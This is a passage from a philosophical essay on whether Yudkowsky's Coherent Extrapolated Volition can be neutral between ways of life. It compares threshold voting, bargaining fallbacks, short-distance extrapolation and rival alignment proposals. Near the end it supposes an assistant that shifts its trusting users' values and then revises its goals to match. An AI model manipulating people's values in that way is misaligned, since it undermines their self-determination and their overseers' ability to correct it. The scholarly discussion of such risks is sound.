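A threshold rule limits what the largest group can do. In the invented society, extrapolation changed support for the tradition from 50 people to 33, for individual choice from 30 to 51, and for communal duty from 20 to 16. Suppose the AI acts only when at least two thirds of the extrapolated people, or 67 of the 100, want it to. The individualists, who would win every vote under majority rule, are 16 people short. The AI therefore imposes no way of life, even though support has shifted a great deal. It can still do things that all three groups want, such as preventing the paperclips.

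The shift still matters because groups can combine. Suppose each group votes as a bloc. Before the extrapolation, the tradition could block any proposal, because the other two groups had only 50 people between them. Afterwards, the individualists' 51 and the third group's 16 make up the 67 needed, so they could open the tradition's holy places to tourists without its consent. The threshold still prevents any one group from ruling alone, but extrapolation has transferred the veto from the tradition to the individualists, because the other two groups now have only 49 people.

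These results depend on the exact threshold. At 70%, the tradition would get its veto back, because 67 people would no longer be enough. At 85%, the communal group would have one too, since the other two groups together have 84. A designer can justify requiring broad agreement without ranking ways of life, but that reason supports 65% about as well as 70%. The designer should therefore fix the number before anyone knows the count.

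A high threshold protects small groups from the AI, but the AI also does less for them, and existing trends continue. In the invented society, the tradition was expected to shrink from 50 to 40 without any AI. A veto wouldn't stop this decline, and if the tradition's members wanted help, they would need the agreement of people who had no interest in giving it.

A plain count also leaves out how much people care. The 16 members of the communal group might barely care about tourists in the holy places, while the 33 traditionalists are horrified. Yudkowsky's original rules gave more weight to wishes that people held with strong emotion or settled conviction. That would help the traditionalists here, but it favours ways of life that teach people to care intensely, and a community would lose influence the better it taught its members to be detached from worldly outcomes.

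### Parliaments and spoilers

In a bargaining scheme, groups trade influence over matters they care about less for influence over those they care about more. The traditionalists might support research into extending life in return for quiet holy places. This could produce something like evenhandedness without the designers deciding what each group needs. But the designers still have to decide what happens if the groups reach no deal.

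Cederborg's objection concerns a fallback that gives everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator. His spoilers sincerely want what is terrible for others and are not making threats as a tactic. Let *q* be the spoilers' share of the population, and suppose a spoiler's rule is worth −100 to everyone else, while any other dictator's rule is worth at most +1. For someone who is not a spoiler, the lottery is worth at most

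(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 1 − 101*q*.

If *q* is 1%, this comes to −0.01, so the majority would rather surrender the future. The lottery is usually even worse, because people also disagree with most of the other possible dictators. If the average non-spoiler dictator would create a future worth only 0.5 to a member of the majority, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.505 to her.

Smaller groups of spoilers would also have far too much power. Suppose they offer to leave everyone alone in return for a share of the world's resources, and that share then becomes worthless to everyone else. If the rest could otherwise reach a future worth 1, they would do better to concede any share up to 101*q* than to face the lottery. Spoilers who made up 0.1% of people could get 10.1% of the future, and those who made up 0.5% could get 50.5%, so each spoiler would have the bargaining power of about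 a hundred ordinary people.

The lottery treats everyone identically. Its justification is that nobody deserves a better chance than anyone else, which does not depend on ranking ways of life. But the lottery gives the most power to the people who would do the most harm. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that anyone who cannot reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

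The spoilers' power differs from the power that bargaining gives a small group of vegans. The vegans use up influence to protect animals and have less left for other things, whereas the spoilers win concessions by agreeing not to use theirs. A different fallback could therefore remove the spoilers' advantage without reducing the vegans' influence.

On Patten's view, spoilers have no claim to neutral treatment, because their aims deny self-determination to others. A designer could follow him and give such aims no weight in the fallback. This is easy to justify when someone wants to create a hell, but harder when a missionary wants to raise other people's children in his faith.

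The fallback could also be that everyone keeps a fair share of resources and cannot use it against others. Patten finds a similar arrangement in Rawls's "exchange branch" of government, where citizens who already have a just distribution of wealth can arrange additional public goods, each paying in proportion to the benefit they receive. A spoiler in this system would keep his own share but could not extract concessions by withholding his agreement. But the designers would need a theory of fair shares, and they would have to say when someone is using his share against others. Leaving everything as it is would avoid both questions, but it would let the rich and powerful bargain from the positions they already hold.

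### Staying close to what people already accept

A more cautious scheme would limit how far the AI extrapolates anyone's wishes. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolated wish *short-distance* if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it. The person would accept a *medium-distance* wish only after long education and argument, though it would then seem obvious. A short-distance scheme would give Fred the box with the diamond but would not try to predict what he would think after fifty years of study.

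This scheme has the simplest neutral justification, because it corrects people only by standards they already hold. It also does the most for existing ways of life, which are the ones Patten wants to protect. Suppose only 2 of the 50 traditionalists would readily agree to leave and nobody else would move, making the count 48, 32 and 20. Under the two-thirds rule, the traditionalists would keep their veto, because the other groups would total only 52 people.

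Short-distance extrapolation leaves many serious mistakes uncorrected. Fred would be horrified by his plan to kill Steve if he hated Steve less, but Yudkowsky classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation. A short-distance scheme might count the murder among Fred's wishes, and only other people's wishes or a separate rule would stop it. Yudkowsky also imagines giving Fred a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway when Fred tells it to stop answering back. He sees little moral difference between killing someone by giving him such a genie and shooting him.

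Distance is not a neutral measure either, because what a person readily accepts depends on what he is used to. Yudkowsky remarks that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would probably regard Fred's loss of hatred as a short step, much like learning where the diamond is. A scientist who often changes her mind would accept many corrections, while a member of a sect that forbids outside books would accept very few, so the scheme would extrapolate her much further than him. The sect's elders would probably call this respect, but a teenager who would have left the sect if he had read the books might disagree.

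The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Neutral justification | Neutral treatment | Neutral effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | Possible, but nobody can revise the rules between people | Good where people can live apart, poor where they must share | No |
| Collective CEV | Possible for most of the design | Equal for persons, not guaranteed for ways of life | No |
| Two-thirds threshold | Possible if the designers fix the number before the count | No group rules alone, but existing arrangements have an advantage | No, though it limits what a shift in support can do |
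| Parliament with a lottery as fallback | Possible | Equal chances, but very unequal bargaining power | No |
| Short-distance extrapolation | Easiest | Best for ways of life people now hold | No, but probably the smallest change from today |

Since every scheme can have a neutral justification and none guarantees neutral effects, a designer who cares about neutrality has to choose mainly by neutrality of treatment. The designer could combine several schemes, giving individuals control over private matters, setting a high threshold for shared ones, and extrapolating only a short distance in both. But this would lose much of the correction that made extrapolation attractive. An AI built this way in 1800 might have left slavery in place if too few people would readily have agreed to end it.

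### Can people revise the designers' choices away?

CEV's defenders also answer worries about the designers' influence by saying that people can change the design. The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" applies first to the individual. Yudkowsky explains that the procedure would check whether Fred wants a certain desire included in his volition before determining from that volition what kind of AI he would want. Fred could exclude his hatred, and a devout woman her envy of people who sleep late on Sundays. This makes the procedure more neutral, because each person's own standard replaces the designer's. The procedure can then rewrite or replace itself as a whole.

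However, revision has to start from some rule, and that rule can determine whether it is itself replaced. Suppose the 51 individualists want majority rule and the other 49 people want a two-thirds rule. If the designers start with majority rule, the individualists can defeat every proposal to change it, 51 to 49. If the designers start with the two-thirds rule, the individualists need 67 votes to replace it and have only 51. Either way, the starting rule stays in place unless people change their minds.

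Yudkowsky withdrew his graded rules about agreement partly for this reason. Under such rules, people could end the need for compromise only by compromising, and he doubted they would ever manage it. He thought a sufficiently strong win might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. This solves the problem for the 51 people who dislike the two-thirds rule, but the 49 would be unable to escape majority rule.

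In this example, the two-thirds rule survives only because too few people can remove it. With idealisation, people could come to approve of the rule they started with. The Greeks' braver selves might well conclude that bravery was the right place to start, and a society that began with knowledge might conclude the same about knowledge. Yudkowsky concedes that different satisfactory starting definitions may lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, although he thinks they might also converge. He suggests that CEV could survey the possible starting and end points to see whether one stands out, perhaps by extrapolating what "humane philosophers" would think of them. But the procedure would need a definition of "humane" before it could consult these philosophers, and the braver Greeks would probably choose different philosophers.

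So self-revision can correct a mistake only if the starting procedure lets people recognise it as one. Self-revision is still useful, though. For example, if the designers underestimated how long people need to think, people might still realise in the time they had that they needed longer.

Designers could also measure their own influence by running several starting procedures and comparing the results, without acting on any of them. The choice between starting with courage and starting with knowledge would matter only if the two led to different rules, and the designers would then know that they were choosing between outcomes. Counting their influence in bits, as Yudkowsky does when he allows three attempts, would not show how much was at stake, because a choice between two end points is at most one bit but could decide whether the tradition kept its veto.

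Yudkowsky points out that a bird chirping in the programmers' window might also change the future enormously. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks designers should have no influence. But unlike the bird, designers who had compared the end points would know which religion their choice would help.

### Neutrality by degrees

If no scheme is neutral in every respect, we can usefully ask how close each one comes to neutrality. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) ask this about chatbots in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that complete political neutrality is impossible because even a moderate view is a political position, doing nothing favours the stronger side, and the idea of neutrality itself involves affirming values such as tolerance. They adopt Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They also grant that neutrality of justification may be possible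 if one accepts that it rests on specific values. Patten's downstream neutrality openly rests on such values, so their argument does not rule it out.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality and rate them on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. None does well on all five. *Uniform neutrality*, which fails only on the user's control, is probably the most useful for extrapolation. A chatbot with this property gives much the same answer whoever asks, so someone who wants to know where to register to vote gets equally good help in a liberal or a conservative state. Designers could test an extrapolation procedure for this property by changing the religion recorded in a person's file and checking that her wishes still received the same weight. The test would not cover the wishes themselves, because the procedure, unlike a chatbot giving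 the address of a polling station, has to consider a believer's religion to work out what he wants.

*Refusal* carries over as the threshold rule, under which the AI does nothing when people disagree. Fisher and colleagues warn that a chatbot can become biased overall if it refuses political questions on only one side. Designers should therefore check whether a threshold blocks requests from people with one way of life more often than requests from others. Refusal by a superintelligence is also more serious than refusal by a chatbot, whose user can ask someone else. *Avoidance*, in which a chatbot says something related instead of answering, hardly carries over. A chatbot can respond to a question about the school budget by mentioning the pupils' ages, but an AI that controls the budget has to decide how much to spend.

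*Reasonable pluralism* means presenting every reasonable view, which requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. The equivalent for an AI that acts is evenhandedness. *Reflective neutrality* means matching each user's own bias, much as an individual scheme follows each person's own extrapolated wishes. Both work for private matters but fail for shared ones. For example, a chatbot can describe several views about the climate in one answer, but an AI that controls the climate has to choose one temperature for everyone in a valley.

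Two of the techniques provide transparency by labelling the bias in a single answer or in a whole system. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would list a system's political leanings and their likely sources. A label for an extrapolation procedure could list the idealisations its designers had tried and how much support each gave to every way of life. This would make it harder for the designers to choose a result in secret. But if they published the label before everyone had committed to a procedure, people would know who stood to gain, and neutrality in expectation would be lost. A label helps a chatbot's user partly because he can switch to another chatbot. The remaining technique, *neutrality through diversity*, depends entirely on such alternatives, so it is unavailable if one AI governs everyone.

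Fisher and colleagues also tested several models, all now superseded, and first had to decide which questions called for neutrality. They wanted a range of views on most political topics but direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers about these rights, which was more neutral than they wanted. They describe their choices as subjective, but anyone who measures degrees of neutrality has to make such choices. A designer who exempted human rights from neutrality would in effect be writing the bill of rights that Yudkowsky left out.

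### Agreement and richer models of value

Some recent proposals give up the aggregation of preferences altogether. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the usual mathematical argument for it, which comes from Harsanyi. Suppose the AI and every person satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, everyone has the same beliefs, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

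*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone with an equal chance of being each person. Equal weights mean little until the utilities share a scale, even if they seem neutral. To set that scale, someone has to decide how a pilgrim's wish to reach a shrine compares with a surfer's wish for a good wave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility theory alone cannot justify such comparisons, and that even one person may have values she cannot compare.

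One proposal would replace the single AI that serves everyone's combined preferences with many AI systems, each following norms for its role that the people concerned have agreed on. A rule about copyright, for example, might give authors a veto even if most users would enjoy copied stories. This makes diversity possible again and removes the need for a common scale. But the designers must still decide who is concerned. If a system teaches children in a village governed by elders, the agreement could be among the parents, the elders, the pupils or the national government, and each choice would suit a different way of life. The designers therefore still have to choose what amounts to an extrapolation base, and they also need a fallback in case the parties don't agree.

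In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems and institutions should use "thick models of value", which record why people care about something as well as what they choose. A ranking of preferences cannot distinguish a value from an addiction or a passing fad, since all three can lead to the same choice. Edelman and colleagues hope to specify the structure of values without deciding their content, and they compare their models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like.

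One of their examples is Moral Graph Elicitation, which co-author Oliver Klingefjord developed with colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in making the choice and filters out slogans and considerations that are only means to something else. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The method combines these judgments into a graph to find the values that the group considers wisest.

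This method does well on neutrality of justification because its designers do not themselves rank the values. But the way it has people express their values is less neutral than it appears. People who at first wanted the chatbot to answer "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" later talked about helping the girl consult trusted mentors and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Many Christians would accept this as a better account of what they care about. However, it omits God's command, which is the whole reason for someone who believes that the command settles the question.

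Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought both the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is better evidence of acceptance than Yudkowsky's imagined conversations. However, the participants were deciding how a chatbot should give advice, and people might be less generous if the losers' land or schools were at stake. The sample also came from one country, whereas CEV's extrapolation base would include people who reject the idea that individuals should compare values in interviews.

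Edelman and colleagues also recommend contractualist reasoning, in which an AI works out which norms people could justify to one another, perhaps by simulating a negotiation or asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This could replace CEV's aggregation rule, but the AI would still need an idealisation, because it would have to predict what people would accept in a discussion they had not had. A believer who refuses to negotiate over God's law would object to that idealisation for the same reasons as before.

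Two other proposals avoid this by relying less on prediction. Kazeev and Phan's fixed standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness resembles generic entanglement, since people with very different aims can use an honest and competent assistant. The lawfulness requirement is less even-handed, because existing laws suit some ways of life better than others. Leibo and colleagues would leave lasting disagreements to local norms and institutions, which is privatisation for communities instead of individuals. This protects communities from the rest of humanity but doesn't protect members who want to live differently from their neighbours.

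## Is falling short of full neutrality a fatal objection?

Every scheme for extrapolating values suits some ways of life better than others, and so do the rivals that rely less on prediction. A critic can turn this into a short argument against all extrapolation:

1. A procedure may govern everyone only if it is neutral.
2. No extrapolation procedure is neutral.
3. Therefore, no extrapolation procedure may govern everyone.

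The conclusion follows only if "neutral" means the same thing in both premises, so the critic has to choose one kind of neutrality and keep to it. A change of meaning is easy to miss because the first premise sounds right when we think about reasons and the second when we think about results. Few people would want to live under an AI whose designers built it because they despised monks, and an AI will clearly affect how many monks there are.

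### The argument under each kind of neutrality

If the critic means neutrality of justification, the second premise is weak. Designers can defend most of CEV with reasons that rank no way of life, such as not wanting to hijack other people's future. If the critic instead asks for reasons that everyone could accept, the second premise is true but the first is hard to believe, because anyone who rejected every reason could veto every arrangement. Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, would reject a ban on theft as firmly as he rejects CEV.

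The second premise is also weak when applied to neutrality of aim, since designers need not want any way of life to gain. Some designers might try three idealisations, run the one under which their own religion grows, and say they chose it because it was the quickest to compute. But that would be a fault in those designers rather than in every extrapolation procedure.

For neutrality of effect, the second premise is true and the first is weak. The basic liberties also have unequal effects, and so does leaving the world alone. The critic also needs a baseline. Neuman (2026) makes this point about charges of bias in general in *Justice After Identity*, using the example of a language model that consistently favours rights, tolerance and equality. Anyone who calls its answers unbiased makes one morality, with its own history, the standard for judging all the others.

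The argument is strongest when neutrality means neutrality of treatment. The second premise is largely true, because even schemes that let people live apart cannot treat every way of life equally on shared matters such as the climate. The first premise is also attractive, since people can reasonably object if an AI accommodates their rivals better than it accommodates them. But "only if" makes this premise very strict. During an epidemic, a government might give extra money to a church hospital because it was the only hospital in the district. This would favour one religion, but few people would say the government had lost its right to govern.

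### The reply that no fair procedure is neutral

CEV's defenders can also answer all four versions at once. They can argue that even the procedures we consider fair are not fully neutral, so if full neutrality were required, no procedure could govern anyone.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, sorts fair procedures by whether we have a separate standard for the right result and whether the procedure is sure to meet it:

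- *Perfect procedural justice* has both. If one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, each can be sure of getting at least half by his or her own estimate.
- *Imperfect procedural justice* has a standard but no sure way to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but no rules of evidence can guarantee this.
- *Pure procedural justice* has no separate standard. Whoever wins a fair lottery has a right to the prize, and this would be equally true if someone else had won.

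All three examples favour somebody. A lottery gives no extra chance to the person who needs the prize most, and a trial that relies on sworn testimony is awkward for a witness whose religion forbids oaths. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the procedure favours the chooser. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. Alice likes both equally, and George likes only chocolate. If Alice cuts between the flavours, George takes the chocolate and gets everything he values, while she gets 50% of what she values. If George cuts, he has to divide the chocolate equally and may leave all the vanilla on one piece. Alice then takes that piece, which is worth 75% to her, and he gets 50%.

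Voting has a similar problem. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites work by Kenneth Arrow and others showing that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking must violate some very mild conditions. The invented society shows one way this can happen. Without any AI, it was expected to have 40 traditionalists, 42 individualists and 18 people devoted to communal duty. Suppose they vote on what to do with a hill and rank the options as follows:

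- Traditionalists (40): shrine, park, farm
- Individualists (42): park, farm, shrine
- Communal group (18): farm, shrine, park

The shrine beats the park by 58 to 42, the park beats the farm by 82 to 18, and the farm beats the shrine by 60 to 40. Whichever option they leave out of the first vote will therefore win the second. Someone has to choose the order, and that choice determines what happens to the hill.

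Gabriel also doubts that designers can build a neutral machine first and add values later. Reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise a numerical reward. This fits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism, more easily than theories on which people have rights that no greater total good can override. So the designers may favour some moral views before they have chosen any values. Yudkowsky makes the general point about his own proposal, writing that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

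### Which kind of procedure is CEV?

CEV is not a case of perfect procedural justice, because Yudkowsky thinks it could go wrong, so he considers an off switch and a Last Judge. In other ways he treats it like a lottery whose result people must accept, whatever it is. He won't let the programmers adjust CEV while it is running, and he won't fix any part of the outcome in advance.

But a lottery is fair only if someone actually draws the numbers. CEV predicts how people would change their minds in discussions they never have. If a believer's extrapolated self leaves the church, the AI has only predicted that he would find the arguments convincing, and that prediction can be mistaken. Yudkowsky himself says that the extrapolation of humankind might be wrong. This makes CEV more like a trial, at least if there is a fact about what people would want.

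An imperfect procedure can be unfair because it makes more mistakes about some people than about others. If a court convicts 2% of innocent defendants from the town and 10% of those from the hills, it is unfair to the hill people even if nobody intended this. An AI that learned about people mostly from written records might similarly predict the wishes of city dwellers better than those of a people with an oral tradition. If that people complained about the unequal errors, the AI's designers could not dismiss the complaint by saying that somebody has to lose.

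### Partial to different degrees

The reply shows that the first premise is too strict, but it doesn't show that all procedures are equally partial. Alice and George can do better than having one cut and the other choose. Each marks the point that divides the cake into two pieces of equal value to him or her, and they cut halfway between the marks. If the chocolate is in the left half, George's mark is a quarter of the way along and Alice's is in the middle, so they cut at three eighths. George takes the left piece, which has 75% of the chocolate, and Alice gets 62.5% of the cake. They still don't get equal value, but neither has a better role. George couldn't have justified insisting on choosing by saying that no way of cutting a cake is perfectly neutral.

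The reply also doesn't show that anyone should run any of these procedures. Similarly, the fact that every surgeon sometimes makes mistakes doesn't give you a reason to have an operation you don't need, even though it is a poor reason to refuse one you do. Gabriel points out that people don't inevitably develop particular forms of AI, so technologists have to decide what to build and why. Designers who say they had to choose some procedure are assuming that they had to build the AI.

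If handing decisions to humanity is still a decision, then whoever made it is responsible for it. Yudkowsky accepts this. When a questioner objected that an AI would solve humanity's problems from outside, he told her to assign the moral responsibility to the Singularity Institute and its donors.

### Neutrality as one reason among others

Patten defends neutrality without accepting the critic's first premise. He thinks a state has a *pro tanto* reason to be neutral between most ways of life, meaning a reason that has real weight but can be outweighed. Exceptions include ways of life that deny self-determination to others. Whether other reasons outweigh neutrality depends on how much the policy reduces people's fair opportunity to live by their own aims, how important its purpose is, and whether the state could achieve that purpose otherwise. It also depends on which aims suffer. A policy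 that denies people a fair opportunity to practise their religion is justified only if it is the least burdensome means to a compelling end.

A council might put a special tax on lacrosse because its fans are keen enough to pay it. The council has nothing against lacrosse and may spend the money on something essential, such as schools. Patten still considers the tax unfair, because an income tax or a general sales tax would not single anyone out. On his view, a state does people an injustice when it disfavours their way of life without properly considering its reasons to be neutral. Unequal treatment is therefore not always unjust, and its justice depends partly on how the state reached its decision.

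This standard is harder for a superintelligence to meet than for a council. Suppose a valley needs protection from floods. A dam would submerge a shrine, while a diversion channel would spare it but cost three times as much. A poor state might have to build the dam, but an AI with vast resources could build the channel. The more an AI can do, the less often it can excuse unequal treatment as necessary. It would have a better excuse in conflicts that no amount of skill could resolve, such as when some people need a dark night sky to worship the stars and others need it bright enough to work by.

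The designers have to meet the same standard when they choose an idealisation. They need to ask which ways of life it would weaken and whether a milder one would correct the same mistakes. Yudkowsky discouraged this sort of forecasting when he charged people money for arguing about CEV's results. But he exempted anyone who wanted to point out a problem, and that exemption should have covered a forecast that one religion would lose most of its support.

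### How far is an AI like a state?

Patten wrote about states, whose citizens can repeal a law or leave. These freedoms are limited, since a farmer without savings or a visa can't emigrate, and repealing a law that suppressed a language does little for people whose grandchildren no longer speak it. But an AI's goal could last much longer than a law. A law with a 5% chance of repeal each year lasts 20 years on average. An AI's rule with a 0.01% chance lasts 10,000 years, so the same yearly unfairness adds up to 500 times as much. Patten would tolerate a small unfairness to save opera from vanishing, but he might not tolerate it for 10,000 years in every country.

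Yudkowsky intended CEV to be temporary. He describes it as "a breathing space to grow up", and expects it to give way to direct voting once people know enough and are wise enough. He says he needs no special rule for this, because people's votes would come to match their extrapolated wishes as they matured. But CEV measures maturity by this match. Suppose a believer has read the arguments against his faith and still goes to church, although the AI predicts that with more thought he would stop. He may understand his faith better than the AI does, but under CEV the mismatch would count as a sign that he had not grown up yet. In a democracy, he could vote whether or not he agreed with a prediction about himself.

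Yudkowsky also denies that CEV has any moral authority, and says he would have no obligation to change his opinions to agree with it. This makes CEV less like a state, which usually claims that its citizens ought to obey. But it doesn't weaken the case for neutrality, because people under a power that claims no right to rule still have to live with what it does, and they have even less to appeal to when it treats them badly.

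Another difference is that Rawls was writing for societies with a democratic culture, and much of CEV's extrapolation base has never lived in a constitutional democracy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, his later work accepts that modern societies will probably always contain many reasonable worldviews. But in a democratic culture, people who disagree about God may still agree that citizens are free and equal. In a passage that Gabriel quotes, Rawls asks for a neutral public conception of justice specifically "in a constitutional democracy".

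Many people reject neutrality as a standard. A village that wants its government to enforce God's law, for example, does not want a neutral government. This helps both defenders and critics of CEV. A defender can ask why an AI for the whole world should have to be neutral. But the designers can't then defend CEV by appealing to ideals of fairness that all citizens share, because the villagers may not share them. The villagers also have good reason to want neutrality from the AI, even if they don't want it at home, because the AI might otherwise enforce the law of someone else's God.

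### Fair principles for people who disagree

Gabriel applies some of Rawls's ideas to AI. He argues that even if someone found the true moral theory, evidence and argument would not persuade everyone of it, and building it into a powerful AI could lead to domination. He therefore looks for fair principles that people with different moralities could endorse, and considers three ways to find them.

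One of Iason Gabriel's proposals is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are his main example, since one person may support them because life is sacred and another because they promote welfare. He finds support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But the support is strongest for rights against being harmed, which give an AI little guidance about what else it should do. Published codes of AI ethics are weaker evidence of a consensus. A review of 84 documents by Jobin and colleagues found agreement on principles such as fairness and privacy, but disagreement about what they meant. People from Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America also had little part in writing the documents.

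Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", if they did not know their own position or beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want a safe AI, some human control, and perhaps special concern for the worst-off. The veil prevents people from favouring themselves, but it doesn't always give one answer. Suppose policy A gives three ways of life benefits of 10, 10 and 1, and policy B gives them 6, 6 and 5. Someone with an equal chance of following each way of life would expect 7 from A and about 5.7 from B. Harsanyi's chooser maximises this average and takes A, but a chooser who wants the worst position to be as good as possible takes B. Neuman concludes that the result depends on assumptions about risk, and doubts that a wealthy person can reason as if he had never been wealthy.

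The third way is to vote and deliberate. Gabriel values this because people's endorsement gives principles a legitimacy that a good argument alone can't. CEV lacks this endorsement because it acts on a prediction that people would approve, and even a correct prediction doesn't remove the need to ask them.

Gabriel wants the process for choosing principles to be fair in the sense of "not conferring arbitrary advantage upon one party". This requirement would be a better first premise for the critic than full neutrality, because a fair procedure can satisfy it. The children's revised way of cutting the cake may give George more value than Alice, but only because of what each likes.

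### The alternatives by the same standard

Designers could write values into the AI directly. This usually requires them to judge which ways of life are good, though a short list of human rights might not. People can at least read the list and object to a clause before anyone runs the AI, which they can't do with an extrapolation that doesn't exist yet. But the list may leave much undecided. In *The Specification Trap*, a paper arguing that fixed goals cannot keep AI reliably aligned, Spizzirri (2026) points out that "be helpful" and "be harmless" conflict whenever a helpful answer would be dangerous. The AI learns how to weigh one against the other during training, in a form that even its designers can't read, so people would learn less from inspecting the list than they might expect.

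An AI could instead follow people's present preferences. This would protect their existing ways of life, but also their prejudices. As Neuman says, a discriminatory policy does not become just by being popular, and people can adapt their preferences to oppression. Following present preferences can also put minorities at a disadvantage, because, as Spizzirri notes, developers who train AI on human ratings usually combine them by averaging or majority vote. If nine out of ten raters prefer answers that call ancestor worship a superstition, the AI will learn to give those answers. Gabriel adds that people have often accepted serious injustices as normal, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to the morality of its time.

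Spizzirri proposes an open specification, in which an AI keeps revising its goals and concepts through contact with people. He thinks fixed values go wrong once they stop changing in response to the people they affect. CEV can also rewrite itself, but it does so by predicting what people would say instead of waiting to hear it. An open specification does better here because a community that loses out can complain and be heard. However, Spizzirri also describes an assistant whose users come to trust it so much that they agree to things they would once have refused. An AI could change people's values in this way and then revise its goals to match. The revisions would also favour whoever talked to it most, so a community that rarely did, such as a silent monastery, would have little influence. Spizzirri admits that nobody knows whether such a system is possible.

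Doing without any such system avoids new departures from neutrality, but it does nothing for ways of life that are already declining. It also leaves avoidable diseases in place, which matters to people in almost every way of life. Yudkowsky says that programmers can always refuse to go ahead, which would leave humanity "no worse off than before". But he also warned in 2004 that careless projects could destroy everyone, and one cautious team can't prevent this by stopping work. Designers should compare CEV with a world without it only if all the other teams would stop too, and otherwise with what those teams would build.

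None of these options is fully neutral, so the critic's original argument would rule out all of them, including doing nothing. They differ less in neutrality than in how easily people can notice and correct an unfair result. An open specification makes this easiest, if someone can build it, and a permanent list of values makes it hardest.

### When a shortfall disqualifies a procedure

Some departures from neutrality should still rule a procedure out, including those the designers could have avoided. The fact that no procedure is fully neutral excuses only unavoidable partiality. If designers could have studied oral traditions as carefully as written ones but didn't, the resulting errors were avoidable. They may still have a good excuse if the fairer procedure would be much more dangerous or would leave serious mistakes uncorrected. Otherwise they should use the fairer procedure, which need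 not mean abandoning extrapolation.

Concealment disqualifies a procedure because it prevents other people from checking whether the designers took neutrality seriously. Yudkowsky thinks a CEV should perhaps not display its reasoning, because people should work out their own philosophies instead of copying the AI's. That may be a good reason for the AI to keep quiet, but it doesn't justify designers hiding a forecast that their idealisation will halve support for a religion. If publishing a forecast would make agreement harder, the designers could wait until everyone has committed to a procedure before making one. But they must not look at a forecast themselves and ask everyone else to commit without seeing it.

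Irreversibility matters because designers will make mistakes. If each of ten design choices independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, roughly the error rate Yudkowsky expected in his own list of rights, the chance that all ten are right is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. At that rate, a procedure that nobody could correct would almost certainly contain a permanent mistake. This doesn't rule out every irreversible act. Preventing human extinction is irreversible in a sense, but it leaves people free to change almost everything else. The problem is an unfairness that its victims can never undo. Letting extrapolated humanity rewrite the rules doesn't solve this if the majority who gained from them would have to agree.

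A procedure should also not make a way of life unliveable. Patten's reasons for neutrality are strongest for commitments such as religion and family, and losing a little support for these commitments is very different from losing any chance to live by them. Tahzib rejected a threshold like this as a definition of neutrality, but it can still be used as a minimum. The condition doesn't protect slaveholders, whose way of life denies self-determination to others, or a sect whose members all freely leave. It would protect the village where the young inherit the land and offices of the old. A cure for ageing would end that way of life if everyone had to take it, but the AI could let the villagers refuse.

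Finally, a procedure is disqualified if it predictably favours its designers, even slightly, because people shouldn't judge their own case and outsiders can't tell whether the designers' stated impartial reasons were the real ones. This objection doesn't apply to an advantage that nobody could have foreseen, since the designers can't have chosen the procedure to get it. The veto that Yudkowsky's later account gives to the project's contributors is a harder case. They can only reject a result, but if they know that the fallback suits them better, they can get it by rejecting everything else. Neuman suggests asking whether a decision would still be defensible if the groups changed places. For example, secular programmers could ask whether they would accept the same idealisation and veto from a team of monks.
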